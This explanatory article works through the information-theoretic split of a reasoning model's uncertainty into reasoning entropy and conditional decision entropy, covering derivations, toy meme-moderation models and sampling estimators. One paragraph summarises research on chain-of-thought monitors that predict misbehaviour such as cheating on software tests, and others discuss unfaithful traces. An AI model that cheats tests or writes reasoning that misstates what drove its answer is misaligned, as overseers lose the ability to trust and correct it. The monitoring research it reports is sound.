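# Splitting a language model's uncertainty into reasoning entropy and decision entropy

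## Models that reason first and decide second

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps before it gives an answer. If a moderator gives such a model an image and asks whether it is hateful, the model first writes a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, which is a few sentences about what the image shows and whom it targets. It then writes its decision, a single yes or no. The model usually samples both the trace and the decision randomly, so a second run on the same image can produce a different trace, a different decision, or both.

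Information theory offers a way to divide that randomness between the two parts. Write x for the input (the image and the question), e for the trace and d for the decision. Then

H(e,d|x) = H(e|x) + H(d|e,x)

where H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The left-hand side is the sequence entropy, the uncertainty of the whole output. Reasoning entropy, H(e|x), is the uncertainty over which trace the model will write. Conditional decision entropy (CDE), H(d|e,x), is the uncertainty that remains about the decision for someone who already knows the trace. The three names come from Mei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *ExPO-HM*, an October paper on detecting hateful memes, where they appear in an appendix as part of an alternative way to compute CDE. The identity itself is textbook information theory and dates from 1948.

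### One token at a time

A language model generates text one token at a time. Tokens are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and the model has a fixed vocabulary of typically tens or hundreds of thousands of them. At each step, it gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) work through a toy example with a vocabulary of four tokens in *The Token Not Taken*. A customer-service model receives the input "refund order please" and computes a raw score, or logit, for each token: 2.5 for looking up the order, 1.35 for escalating the case, 1.0 for asking a clarifying question and −1.0 for denying the request. The softmax function exponentiates these scores and divides each result by the sum of the results, giving probabilities of 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019.

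A separate piece of software, the decoder, picks one token and appends it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. The probability of a whole output is therefore the product of each token's probability given the text before it. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, so the customer-service model would deny the request in about two of every hundred runs.

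Temperature, written T, sets how far the draw strays from the favourite. The decoder divides every score by T before it applies softmax. Small values sharpen the distribution and large ones flatten it, as Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025), in *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, explain. For the same four tokens, Hydari and Iqbal's figures are:

| Next token | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
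|---|---|---|---|
| Look up order | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| Escalate case | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
| Ask to clarify | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
| Deny request | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so software usually treats that setting as greedy decoding. Two runs can still differ, because many servers process a user's prompt in a batch with other people's, and the batch size can change the order of the arithmetic and therefore the rounding. If two tokens are nearly tied, the difference in rounding can change which one is chosen.

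Swapping one token matters because every later token depends on it. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 9.5 × 10⁹³ possible 20-token continuations, and a reasoning trace can run to thousands of tokens. Wu and colleagues sampled 1,024 traces per question at each of a dozen temperatures. On one competition problem (counting the zeros of a nested sine function), only two of the 1,024 traces at T = 0.7 reached the right solution, and none did at T = 0.9.

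### Where the trace ends and the decision begins

Developers usually separate the reasoning from the decision with tags. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) gave its model R1-Zero a template that asks for the reasoning inside "think" tags and the answer inside "answer" tags. Training rewarded correct final answers and adherence to the format with equal weight, but did not constrain the content of the reasoning. Mei and colleagues use the same layout, where e is the text between the think tags and d is the text between the answer tags.

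The model generates its trace token by token, by the same sampling that later produces the answer, so the tags do not mark a change of mechanism. Hydari and Iqbal warn against treating variation between traces as a sign that the network is secretly searching through lines of argument. It may just be sampling over a longer text. Each trace still induces its own distribution over answers, as *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) describes, and many different traces can lead to the same answer.

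A model's decision does not always match the conclusion of its reasoning trace. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) put reasoning models under adversarial pressure and recorded when their stated answers first flipped. For Qwen3-32B on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, the trace was still correct in 50.0% of those cases. On GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school arithmetic problems, the share was 32%. There the answer is the last line of the calculation, so it has little room to differ from the trace. The decision can therefore have uncertainty of its own, and the amount may well depend on the task.

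### Surprisal, entropy and conditional entropy

The measure of uncertainty comes from communications engineering. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), Shannon described a source of text that chooses each symbol with probabilities that depend on the symbols before it. This description also roughly fits a language model. Shannon made samples by hand. He opened a book at random, noted a letter, turned to another page, read until he found that letter, and copied the one after it.

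Modern treatments, such as Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues (2026), in *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption*, start from the surprisal of a single outcome v, which is large when the outcome was improbable:

surprisal of v = −log₂ p(v)

A fair coin that lands heads carries a surprisal of 1 bit. Take instead a coin so biased that it lands heads 99 times in 100. Heads now carries about 0.0145 bits, next to nothing, while tails carries 6.64 bits. Entropy is the average surprisal, with each outcome weighted by its probability:

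H(V) = −Σ p(v) log₂ p(v)

For the fair coin this comes to 1 bit. For the 99-to-1 coin it comes to 0.99 × 0.0145 + 0.01 × 6.64, or 0.081 bits: the rare outcome is very surprising but hardly ever happens. Entropy reaches zero only when one outcome is certain, and for a given number of outcomes it is highest when all are equally likely. (Many papers use the natural logarithm, which gives the result in nats; 1 bit is 0.693 nats.)

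For the customer-service table, the formula gives 0.69 bits at T = 0.5, 1.39 at T = 1 and 1.78 at T = 2, where the maximum for four tokens is 2 bits. The network's scores are the same in all three columns, so an entropy figure is hard to interpret without knowing the temperature used to compute it. Wu and colleagues always compute entropy from the probabilities before any temperature adjustment. Their average still rose with the sampling temperature, because a higher temperature makes improbable tokens more likely to be picked, and the model then continues from them.

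Joint entropy applies the same formula to pairs of outcomes:

H(V,W) = −Σ p(v,w) log₂ p(v,w)

Two separate fair coins have a joint entropy of 2 bits. If someone glues the second coin to the first so that they always match, the joint entropy drops to 1 bit, because only two pairs remain possible. Conditional entropy measures how uncertain W still is, on average, for someone who has already seen V:

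H(W|V) = Σ p(v) H(W|V=v)

Suppose the first coin is fair. If it lands heads, a referee tosses a second fair coin, and if it lands tails, the referee lays the second coin tails up. The second coin has 1 bit of entropy after heads and none after tails, so its conditional entropy given the first is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5 bits. The three possible pairs have probabilities ¼, ¼ and ½, so the joint entropy is 1.5 bits. This equals the first coin's 1 bit plus the 0.5 bits of conditional entropy. Shannon showed that joint entropy always equals the entropy of the first variable plus the conditional entropy of the second given the first.

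If the first coin is the trace and the second is the decision, the sum becomes the identity that Mei and colleagues use. Their notation can mislead because they write H(d|e,x) both for the entropy of the decision after one particular trace and for the average over many traces. In the coin example, the per-trace decision entropy is 1 bit after heads and 0 bits after tails, and CDE is the average, 0.5 bits. A model with a CDE of 0.5 bits on some input may therefore have no single trace with a decision entropy of 0.5 bits.

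### Why one confidence number is ambiguous

A common way to gauge a model's confidence is to ask it the same question many times and see how often the answers agree. Suppose a moderation team runs a model 100 times on one image and gets 50 yeses and 50 noes. At least two quite different models could have produced that result.

Model A writes one of two traces with equal probability. One interprets the image as an attack on a religious group and always ends in yes, and the other interprets it as a harmless pun and always ends in no. Model B writes the same trace every time, mentioning both interpretations, and then answers yes or no with equal probability. Answer entropy and sequence entropy are both 1 bit for each model, because each has two equally likely outputs. Only the split distinguishes them. Model A has 1 bit of reasoning entropy and a CDE of zero, while Model B has zero reasoning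 entropy and a CDE of 1 bit. The remedies would differ too, because Model A's problem is how it interprets the image, while Model B's is that its reasoning doesn't determine the answer.

Several recent papers criticize this loss of information. According to the survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), disagreement between runs can reveal that an answer is fragile, but it does not identify the intermediate decision that caused the instability. *U-Space* (2026) raises a similar objection to estimators that compress everything into one score. *Probability is Not Enough* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes nearly the same distinction as the entropy split. It separates uncertainty about the answer before the model has committed to any reasoning path, which researchers often estimate by repeated sampling, from uncertainty given the path the model took. However, it defines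 uncertainty given the path in terms of the chance that the final answer is correct, which requires an answer key, while CDE needs only the model's own probabilities.

Another popular measure is the probability the model gives to its answer tokens at the end of the trace, but this can be high whether or not the answer is right. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026), a study of models that take both images and text, had a model reason and answer, then do both again with the first round still in view. After this one extra round, the probability of the answer rose almost to 1. The paper uses the term implicit answer conditioning for this effect, in which settling on an answer in the trace makes that answer probable. According to the paper, a weaker form of it also occurs in ordinary one-round reasoning.

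### Correctness, calibration and faithfulness

Mei and colleagues base CDE on the hope that "good reasoning should lead to a sharp and correct decision". Entropy measures how sharp the decision is. Whether sharpness is accompanied by anything else is an empirical question, and a reader might hope for at least three different things.

Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues point out that entropy depends only on the model's predictive distribution, while correctness depends on a set of valid answers outside the model. They see no reason in principle why entropy and correctness should correlate, although many experiments have found that they often do.

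Calibration is a weaker demand. It asks that confidence match the rate of success, so that of all the answers a model gives with 80% confidence, 80% are right. A model that puts 0.99 on its decision for each of 100 images has a decision entropy of 0.081 bits every time. If it gets 99 of them right, it is well calibrated. If it gets 70 right, it is badly overconfident, and the entropy is still 0.081 bits. The usual yardstick is expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

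ECE = Σ (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − mean confidence in the bin|

All the answers from the model with 70 right answers fall in one bin, and its ECE is 0.29. Li and colleagues found larger errors in real scores when they tested eight models on four sets of mathematics problems. Standard confidence scores that pool token probabilities over the whole response had average calibration errors between 32.7% and 42.4%. Calibration is a property of a batch of answers, so even perfect calibration doesn't guarantee that the model is right about the image in front of the moderator.

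Faithfulness is the degree to which the trace reflects what actually produced the decision. A model might write two careful sentences about a caption when it answered yes because of a flag in the background. Even if its answer were correct and its confidence well calibrated, the explanation would mislead a moderator who relied on it. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) reviews experiments that give some reason to worry about this. In some, researchers cut a trace off midway and forced the model to answer at once, and often the answer did not change, especially in larger models. In others, researchers tampered with the logic of the reasoning and correct answers stayed correct. An answer that is settled before the reasoning ends may depend little on the reasoning, but it may also be that the first half of the trace was enough to produce it.

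## How the chain rule splits the entropy, and what the split leaves out

### From a product of probabilities to a sum of entropies

A model produces a trace with probability p(e|x) and then, with the trace in view, a decision with probability p(d|e,x). The probability of the pair is the product of the two:

p(e,d|x) = p(e|x) × p(d|e,x)

The negative logarithm turns this product into a sum of surprisals:

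−log₂ p(e,d|x) = −log₂ p(e|x) − log₂ p(d|e,x)

This split holds for each individual output. If a trace has probability 0.2 and the decision after it has probability 0.9, the pair has probability 0.18. The pair's surprisal is 2.47 bits, the sum of 2.32 bits for the trace and 0.15 bits for the decision.

Entropy is average surprisal, so the next step is to average both sides over all possible pairs, weighting each pair by its probability:

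H(e,d|x) = −Σₑ Σ_d p(e,d|x) log₂ p(e|x) − Σₑ Σ_d p(e,d|x) log₂ p(d|e,x)

In the first double sum, the logarithm does not involve d. For any given trace, the weights p(e,d|x) add up over all decisions to p(e|x), so the double sum shrinks to a single one:

−Σₑ p(e|x) log₂ p(e|x) = H(e|x)

In the second double sum, the weight p(e,d|x) is again p(e|x) × p(d|e,x), and the factor p(e|x) can move outside the inner sum:

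Σₑ p(e|x) × [−Σ_d p(d|e,x) log₂ p(d|e,x)] = H(d|e,x)

The term in square brackets is the entropy of the decision after one trace, and the outer sum averages it over traces. Adding the two results gives H(e,d|x) = H(e|x) + H(d|e,x).

TU Berlin's online textbook chapter *Joint Entropy and Conditional Entropy* interprets the two terms as description lengths. To report what a model did, someone first describes the trace, which takes H(e|x) bits on average, and then the decision, which takes another H(d|e,x) bits on average for a listener who already has the trace.

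The derivation doesn't depend on which part the model wrote first. A model that wrote its decision and then an explanation would satisfy the same equation, because p(d|x) × p(e|d,x) is the same joint probability. The equation therefore can't show whether the trace produced the decision.

### One trace and the average over traces

Mei and colleagues define CDE and their training reward using H(d|e,x) for a single trace, but their estimator averages it over 16 traces for each meme and then over every meme in the validation set. For one input, the chain rule requires the average over that input's traces. It also holds for a whole dataset if all three terms are averaged over the same inputs.

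The difference matters because a single trace can make the decision less certain. Suppose that in nine runs out of ten a model describes a meme as an obvious slur and always answers yes. In the tenth it describes the caption as possibly quoting someone to condemn them, then answers yes or no with equal probability. Over all runs the answer is yes 95% of the time, which gives an entropy of 0.286 bits. CDE is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1, or 0.1 bits. But a moderator who reads the tenth trace goes from 0.286 bits of uncertainty to a full bit, having learned that the case is harder than it looked.

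On average, knowing the trace cannot raise the uncertainty. *Some Useful Information Inequalities*, a set of lecture slides from the Chinese University of Hong Kong, proves this in one line, but the proof uses a quantity that is not in the three-term split.

### A second route, through disagreement between runs

Someone who sees only the decisions, and never the traces, faces the marginal distribution. It mixes the decisions from all traces in proportion to how often the model writes each trace:

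p(d|x) = Σₑ p(e|x) p(d|e,x)

Its entropy, H(d|x), is the marginal decision entropy. This is the uncertainty that shows up as disagreement when a team runs the model repeatedly on one image. It splits into two parts of its own:

H(d|x) = H(d|e,x) + I(e;d|x)

The last term is the reasoning-decision mutual information, which measures how many bits of uncertainty about the decision disappear, on average, once the trace is known. It is also the average distance between the decision distribution after a particular trace and the marginal one, where the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

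I(e;d|x) = Σₑ p(e|x) Σ_d p(d|e,x) log₂ [p(d|e,x) / p(d|x)]

For the slur example, the divergence is 0.074 bits for the common trace and 1.198 bits for the rare one. Weighted by 0.9 and 0.1, they average 0.186 bits, which is the difference between the marginal decision entropy (0.286) and CDE (0.1). A Kullback–Leibler divergence is never negative, so mutual information isn't either, and CDE can't exceed the marginal decision entropy. The two are equal only if every trace leads to the same distribution over decisions.

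Mutual information is symmetric, so it also equals H(e|x) − H(e|d,x), the reduction in uncertainty about the trace for someone who learns the decision. Neither difference can be larger than the entropy it starts from, which gives a bound:

I(e;d|x) ≤ min(H(e|x), H(d|x))

For a yes-or-no decision, the right-hand side is at most 1 bit, no matter how long the trace is. If a model writes 200 tokens with an average entropy of 0.3 bits each, its reasoning entropy is 60 bits. Knowing the decision would reduce that by at most 1 bit, so most of the variation in such traces is unrelated to the decision.

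The three-term split contains sequence entropy, reasoning entropy and CDE, but it only sets limits on the marginal decision entropy, H(d|x). H(d|x) must be at least CDE and at most the smaller of the sequence entropy and the logarithm of the number of possible decisions. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* (Papamichalis and Ruane, 2026) derives a similar upper limit from a stripped trace, in which a placeholder replaces every connective ("wait", "thus") and formatting token. The entropy of the answer cannot exceed the entropy of the stripped trace plus the uncertainty about the answer that remains once that trace is known.

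### Three toy models

Three new toy models, with letters unrelated to the earlier ones, illustrate how much room these limits leave. Each model decides whether a meme is hateful and writes one of two traces with equal probability, so its reasoning entropy is 1 bit.

Model A interprets the meme as an attack in one trace and then answers yes with probability 0.99. In the other trace, it interprets the meme as a pun and answers no with probability 0.99. Model B gives different reasons for the same verdict in its two traces, and answers yes with probability 0.99 after either one. Model C describes the image in both traces without reaching a verdict, then answers yes or no with equal probability.

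| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence entropy | 1.081 | 1.081 | 2 |
| Reasoning entropy | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| CDE | 0.081 | 0.081 | 1 |
| Marginal decision entropy | 1 | 0.081 | 1 |
| Mutual information | 0.919 | 0 | 0 |
| Chance that two runs agree | 50% | 98% | 50% |

Models A and B have the same values for all three terms of the split, but model A is equally likely to give either verdict on each run, while model B gives the same one almost every time. With these values, marginal decision entropy can range from 0.081 bits to 1 bit, and model B is at the minimum and model A at the maximum. A moderator who runs model A once sees a trace followed by a 99% confident answer, but the next run has an even chance of giving the opposite answer with the same confidence.

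Vote counts distinguish A from B but, as with the earlier pair of models, not A from C. The same limitation applies to a fallback that Mei and colleagues suggest for models whose probabilities are not accessible, which is to sample 16 responses and compute the entropy of the verdicts. This estimates H(d|x), which for model A is about twelve times as large as CDE. They also suggest a closer substitute for CDE, which is to hold a trace fixed and resample only what follows it. One version of the confidence score in *TrAC* (2026) combines features from asking for the answer again after a finished trace with the vote share and answer entropy across several traces.

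In Model A, certainty can also grow without the right answer becoming more likely. The decision has an entropy of 1 bit before the model writes a trace and 0.081 bits after either trace. Suppose the right answer is yes. The first trace raises the probability of yes from 0.5 to 0.99, a gain of 0.99 bits in log-probability, and the second lowers it to 0.01, a loss of 5.64 bits. The average change is a loss of 2.33 bits. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues use a similar example, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, to prove that a fall in answer entropy does not imply a gain for the true answer.

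No choice of numbers would turn this average loss into a gain. The probability of any particular answer, averaged over the model's own traces, equals its marginal probability, here 0.5. The average of a logarithm is never greater than the logarithm of the average, so for a fixed right answer, the average log-probability after reasoning cannot exceed the log of the marginal probability. A positive average gain is possible only if it is measured from a different baseline, such as the probability the model gives the answer without any trace, or averaged over a selection of traces.

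### The same algebra for ensembles of models

Long before reasoning models existed, machine-learning researchers applied the second route to ensembles, which are groups of models trained separately on the same task. With models θ in place of traces, the entropy of the ensemble's pooled prediction equals the average entropy of the individual models' predictions plus the mutual information between the prediction and the choice of model. *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (2017) used a decomposition of this kind to choose which data to collect next.

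Researchers in that literature usually call the average entropy "aleatoric" uncertainty, which comes from chance and would remain however much the models learned. They call the mutual information "epistemic" uncertainty, which comes from ignorance and could be removed with more data. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) explain these names in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. Fixing one model means assuming that its probabilities are the true ones, so any entropy left over must be due to chance. Disagreement between the models then reflects a lack of knowledge about which of them is right.

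Model A's 0.919 bits of mutual information should not be called ignorance, because its traces are not rival models of the world. They come from a single network with fixed weights, and they differ because the decoder draws tokens at random. If one trace were slightly more probable than the other, greedy decoding would always choose it, and the mutual information would fall to zero although the network had learned nothing. Model B has zero mutual information even if "yes" is the wrong answer and the network has never seen the symbol that would show why.

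The labels can also be reversed. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, used the same equation with clarifications of the question in place of models. For "Who is the president of this country?", one clarification specifies that the country is the US, and others name other countries. The answers differ between clarifications because the question is ambiguous, and further learning would not remove the ambiguity. Hou and colleagues therefore interpret the mutual information as aleatoric uncertainty, although it is usually labelled epistemic.

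Either reading could fit model A. The meme may be open to two interpretations, so that the disagreement between traces resembles Hou and colleagues' ambiguous question. Or the model may not know that a word in the caption is a slur, and so guess between attack and pun. The mutual information is 0.919 bits in both cases, and telling them apart requires facts about the meme.

The usual names are also disputed for ensembles. Wimmer and colleagues accept the equation but object to treating mutual information as a measure of ignorance. For example, two people could be betting on a coin. The first knows nothing about it and considers every bias between 0 and 1 equally likely. The second knows that it has either two heads or two tails, but not which. The entropy of the next toss is 1 bit for both. But the mutual information is 1 bit for the second person and only 0.28 bits for the first, who knows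 less.

Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, argue that the mutual information is only an estimate of how far a model's uncertainty would fall with unlimited new data, and that this estimate can be highly inaccurate. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) derives the two classic terms from a model's expected loss, along with a third for grounding in something external to the model. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) measured aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty separately in the reasoning traces of five small models on mathematical and logical problems. Epistemic uncertainty was lower on incorrect traces than on correct ones, the reverse of what one would expect if it tracked ignorance in the ordinary sense.

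### When the sum fails

The chain rule is exact only when all its terms refer to the same random process. Published scores often depart from the rule in ways that look harmless.

The split requires a fixed boundary between trace and decision. Suppose a model always writes the same argument, then writes "so this is hateful" or "so this is harmless" with equal probability, and finally copies that conclusion between its answer tags. If the decision begins at the answer tag, reasoning entropy is 1 bit and CDE is zero. If it begins at the concluding sentence, reasoning entropy is zero and CDE is 1 bit. The total is the same either way, but comparing two models is meaningless if only one writes its conclusion before the tag.

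Real traces often restate the answer. Papamichalis and Ruane fed shortened traces back to models and found that a quarter to a half of the resulting accuracy came from copying answers already in the traces. A near-zero CDE after such a trace may show only that the model can copy.

A probe can also shift the boundary between reasoning and decision. Methods such as *TrAC* add a short cue after the finished trace to get a second answer. The model then conditions on both the trace and the cue, so the resulting distribution may differ from the one that produced the original decision.

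All three terms must also come from the same sampling distribution. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model generates one of two traces with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and after either trace generates one of two decisions with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. Its reasoning entropy is 0.722 bits and its CDE is 0.469 bits. At temperature 0.5, if the temperature applies directly to each choice, these fall to 0.323 and 0.095 bits, and sequence entropy is 0.418 bits. A researcher who sampled whole outputs at temperature 0.5 but computed reasoning entropy from the unadjusted probabilities would subtract 0.722 from 0.418 and get a CDE of −0.304 bits, which is impossible. The same problem arises if one model generates the traces and another supplies the decision probabilities.

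Finally, to get the entropy of a whole trace, we have to sum token entropies, not average them. The chain rule extends to any number of variables, so the entropy of a trace is the sum of the entropies of its tokens, each given the text before it and averaged over the texts the model might have written. Many papers divide by the number of tokens so that long and short texts are comparable. *Reasoning Strategies in Large Language Models* (2025) averages token entropies over the rationale, does the same for the answer, and then takes the midpoint of the two averages, which gives the answer as much weight as the rationale even if the answer is a single token. For a 100-token rationale with 0.2 bits per token and a one-token answer with 0.5 bits, this score is 0.35. If those figures are averages over the model's outputs, the sequence entropy is 20.5 bits.

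Mei and colleagues also average token entropies when a label, such as an attack type, takes several tokens. To save computation, they compute entropy from only the 10 to 50 most probable tokens. Both shortcuts may be reasonable for ranking models, but the resulting CDE no longer exactly equals the term in the chain rule.

### Reasoning as information gain

Mutual information can also be used to define the usefulness of reasoning as the amount of uncertainty it removes. Published definitions differ in what the uncertainty is about and where the measurement starts.

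Guo (2025), in *Measuring Reasoning Utility in LLMs via Conditional Entropy Reduction*, defines the utility of a reasoning chain Z for an answer Y to a question X as

I(Y;Z|X) = H(Y|X) − H(Y|X,Z)

With e in place of Z and d in place of Y, this is the mutual information of the second route. Guo also defines the gain of step k as the entropy of the answer given the first k−1 steps minus its entropy given the first k. The gains add up to the total reduction in entropy, because each step's final entropy is the next step's starting entropy.

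Guo's practical measure is a different quantity. A separate model, the inspector, receives the question, part of the chain and the tokens of the reference answer one by one, and Guo averages the entropy of its predictions over those tokens. At step zero the inspector has the question but no reasoning, so the starting value is a no-trace decision entropy instead of the marginal H(d|x). These can differ greatly. A model that always answers yes when it must answer immediately, but answers yes and no equally often after reasoning, has a no-trace decision entropy of zero and a marginal decision entropy of 1 bit. If its CDE is also 1 bit, the reduction measured from the no-trace value is −1 bit, while the true mutual information, which can never be negative, is zero.

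In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) keep the marginal as the starting point. They study monitors, models that read a trace to predict whether the output will show misbehavior, such as cheating on a software test. For one sampled trace and output, their measure is the log-probability of the output given its own trace, minus the log of the output's average probability over a group of traces for the same prompt. In model A, the first trace followed by "yes" scores log₂(0.99/0.5), or 0.986 bits. The same trace followed by "no" scores −5.64 bits, but "no" follows that trace only 1% of the time, so the average is 0.919 bits.

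Anwar and colleagues prove that a trace can help a monitor only if this mutual information is above zero. They also show that a positive value isn't enough, since the shared information may concern an aspect of the output that the monitor isn't looking for. The value can also be positive when the trace is an after-the-fact explanation or contains parts of the output.

The definition in Ton, Taufiq and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in LLMs through Information Theory*, involves the correct answer instead of the model's own. They write Y for the correct answer and X_j for the state of the model's reasoning after step j, and define the information gain of that step as

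I(Y; X_j | X_{j−1}) = E[log p(Y|X_j)] − E[log p(Y|X_{j−1})]

where E is an average over a dataset of problems. (The equality requires each state to retain what the previous one contained, as it does when X_j is all the text so far.) One of their examples asks for z = 2(u + v) with u = 12 and v = 13. A sound first step finds that the sum is 25, which makes the correct answer, 50, easier to predict. If the model cannot add, then under their assumptions neither the failed step nor any later one provides information about the correct answer, and the gain stays at zero from there on.

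Ton and colleagues estimate these probabilities by training a second model, the supervisor, to predict the correct answer from partial reasoning. The average gain cannot be negative when p is the true distribution of correct answers, but the gain for a single trace can be. They treat a zero or negative gain as a sign that the step went wrong.

Model A would get opposite scores under the two kinds of definition. Suppose that for each meme in a large set, it chooses at random between its attack trace and its pun trace, regardless of what the meme shows. Its traces carry 0.919 bits of information about its own verdicts, so its reasoning would score as highly useful on a measure based on those verdicts. Its information gain in Ton and colleagues' sense is zero, because the traces carry no information about the correct labels.

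## Estimating the entropies from samples

The formulas for these entropies sum over every trace a model might write. There are too many traces to list, so researchers run the model several times and estimate the sums from the traces it writes. An estimator is biased if its average over many repetitions differs from the true value, and it has high variance if its results vary widely between repetitions. Sampling more traces reduces the variance but leaves some biases unchanged.

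### Averaging surprisals

Entropy is average surprisal, so the most direct estimate of reasoning entropy is an average over sampled traces (the hat marks an estimate):

Ĥ(e|x) = (1/K) × Σₖ −log₂ p(eₖ|x)

To estimate the entropy of the traces for an input x, a program samples K traces, adds up the surprisals of the tokens in each, and averages the K totals. If each run continues through the decision and the totals include the decision's tokens, the average estimates sequence entropy instead. The model already computes the token probabilities when it samples, so this takes little more compute than generating the text. The estimate is unbiased for any K, even K = 1, because entropy is defined as the expected surprisal of a randomly drawn trace.

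The usual measure of scatter for an average of K samples is its standard error, the standard deviation of a single sample divided by √K. If a model's traces average about 200 bits of surprisal, with a standard deviation of 20 bits, the standard error for 16 traces is 20/√16, or 5 bits.

A total of 200 bits is a realistic order of magnitude. In *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026) estimated the total entropy of whole outputs from three families of language models, using 100 prompts per task and 100 outputs per prompt. The instruction-tuned versions' totals ranged from 40.5 to 108 nats on mathematics problems and from 16.2 to 126 nats (182 bits) on coding. An error of 5 bits would be small compared with a total of that size, but much larger than the entropy of a yes-or-no decision, which is at most 1 bit.

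### Using the whole next-token distribution

Some of this scatter is avoidable. At each step, the plain estimator uses only the probability of the token the decoder picked. A program can instead record the entropy of the whole next-token distribution and add these entropies up along each sampled trace:

Ĥ(e|x) = (1/K) × Σₖ Σₜ H(next token | x, first t−1 tokens of eₖ)

At a position where one token has probability 0.99 and another 0.01, the plain estimator records 0.0145 bits in 99 runs out of 100 and 6.64 bits in the other, a standard deviation of 0.66 bits. Using the exact entropy gives 0.081 bits every time. This equals the plain estimator's average, so the second method is also unbiased. Replacing a random quantity with its conditional average in this way is called Rao-Blackwellization. Some variation remains because different traces pass through different positions.

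In *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) tested the method on Kullback–Leibler divergence, which has the same token-by-token structure as entropy. They compared a small model, GPT-2, before and after training it to write positive film reviews, with 4,000 samples for each of 512 prompts. Both methods gave an average estimate of 6.76, but the standard deviation of an estimate from a single sample was 0.16 with the plain method and 0.11 with the exact one. Plain sampling would need about twice as many outputs to be equally precise.

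Amini and colleagues also state a theorem that the exact method never has the higher variance. This is true at each token position alone, but it can fail for the sum. Suppose a model writes two tokens. The first is A with probability ⅔ and B with probability ⅓. After A, the second token is A or B with equal probability, and after B it is always A. The three possible outputs each have probability ⅓, so every sample has a surprisal of 1.585 bits and the plain estimator has no variance. The summed entropies are 1.918 bits when the first token is A and 0.918 bits when it is B. Their average is also 1.585 bits, but their standard deviation is 0.47. The same problem occurs with the quantity Amini and colleagues estimate if the reference model gives all four two-token strings equal probability. In the plain total, the lower surprisal of A offsets the extra uncertainty after it, and the exact method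 removes the offset. Real outputs may rarely follow this pattern, and the measured reduction in variance for GPT-2 was substantial. Ahmed and Singh (2026), in *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning*, also chose a Rao-Blackwellized estimator for entropy because they considered plain estimates too variable.

The papers disagree about how much computation the exact method takes. Amini and colleagues point out that sampling a token already requires a score for every entry in the vocabulary, so one more sum over the vocabulary does not change the order of the running time. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, call the exact method computationally prohibitive for long sequences and mention a shortage of GPU memory. A program could well run out of memory if it stores the full distribution at every position, but it should not if it computes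 each entropy during generation and keeps only the resulting number.

For long outputs, Yang and colleagues therefore go back to plain surprisal. They prove that as an output grows, its surprisal per token approaches the average of the exact entropies along the output. But the chain rule applies to totals, and their bound on the variance of the difference between total surprisal and total exact entropy grows in proportion to the number of tokens. The typical difference between the totals can therefore grow with the square root of the length, even as the difference per token shrinks towards zero.

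Limiting the length of outputs lowers either estimate. If generation stops after 4,000 tokens, as in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the estimate omits the entropy that later tokens would have added. Cheng and colleagues show that this shortfall is small if outputs rarely reach the limit, but sampling more outputs with the same limit doesn't remove it. Restricting each position to its most probable tokens also lowers the entropy there, whether or not the program rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. Cheng and colleagues used the 100 most probable tokens, and their main findings held when they recomputed the entropies with 5,000.

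### CDE from label probabilities

With access to the model's probabilities, CDE for a yes-or-no decision is much easier to estimate than reasoning entropy. A program samples K traces and stops each one where the decision begins. It reads off the probabilities of the labels, computes the per-trace decision entropy, and averages:

Ĥ(d|e,x) = (1/K) × Σₖ H(d|eₖ,x)

Estimating CDE does not require sampling decisions. If the labels are single tokens, it takes one step of computation per trace beyond generating the K traces. The estimate is unbiased because each trace's decision entropy is a random draw from a distribution whose mean is CDE. With two labels, each draw lies between 0 and 1 bit, so its standard deviation is at most 0.5 bits. For the 16 traces that Mei and colleagues use, the standard error is therefore at most 0.125 bits.

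An unbiased estimate can still be inaccurate for a single input. The model in the earlier example calls a meme an obvious slur in nine traces out of ten and is undecided after the tenth, so its CDE is 0.1 bits. There is a 0.9¹⁶, or 18.5%, chance that a sample of 16 traces includes none of the undecided kind, and the estimate is then exactly zero. Averaging over a whole validation set, as Mei and colleagues do, reduces the effect of such misses.

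Their estimator is correct, but one step in its derivation is not. After sampling traces from the model, Mei and colleagues weight each trace's entropy by its probability p(eₖ|x), and then replace that probability with 1/K as an approximation. For a trace with 200 bits of surprisal, p(eₖ|x) is about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹, nowhere near 1/16. The weight should never appear. Probable traces already turn up more often in the sample, so weighting them by probability as well would count it twice. The correct step goes directly from the expectation to the plain average:

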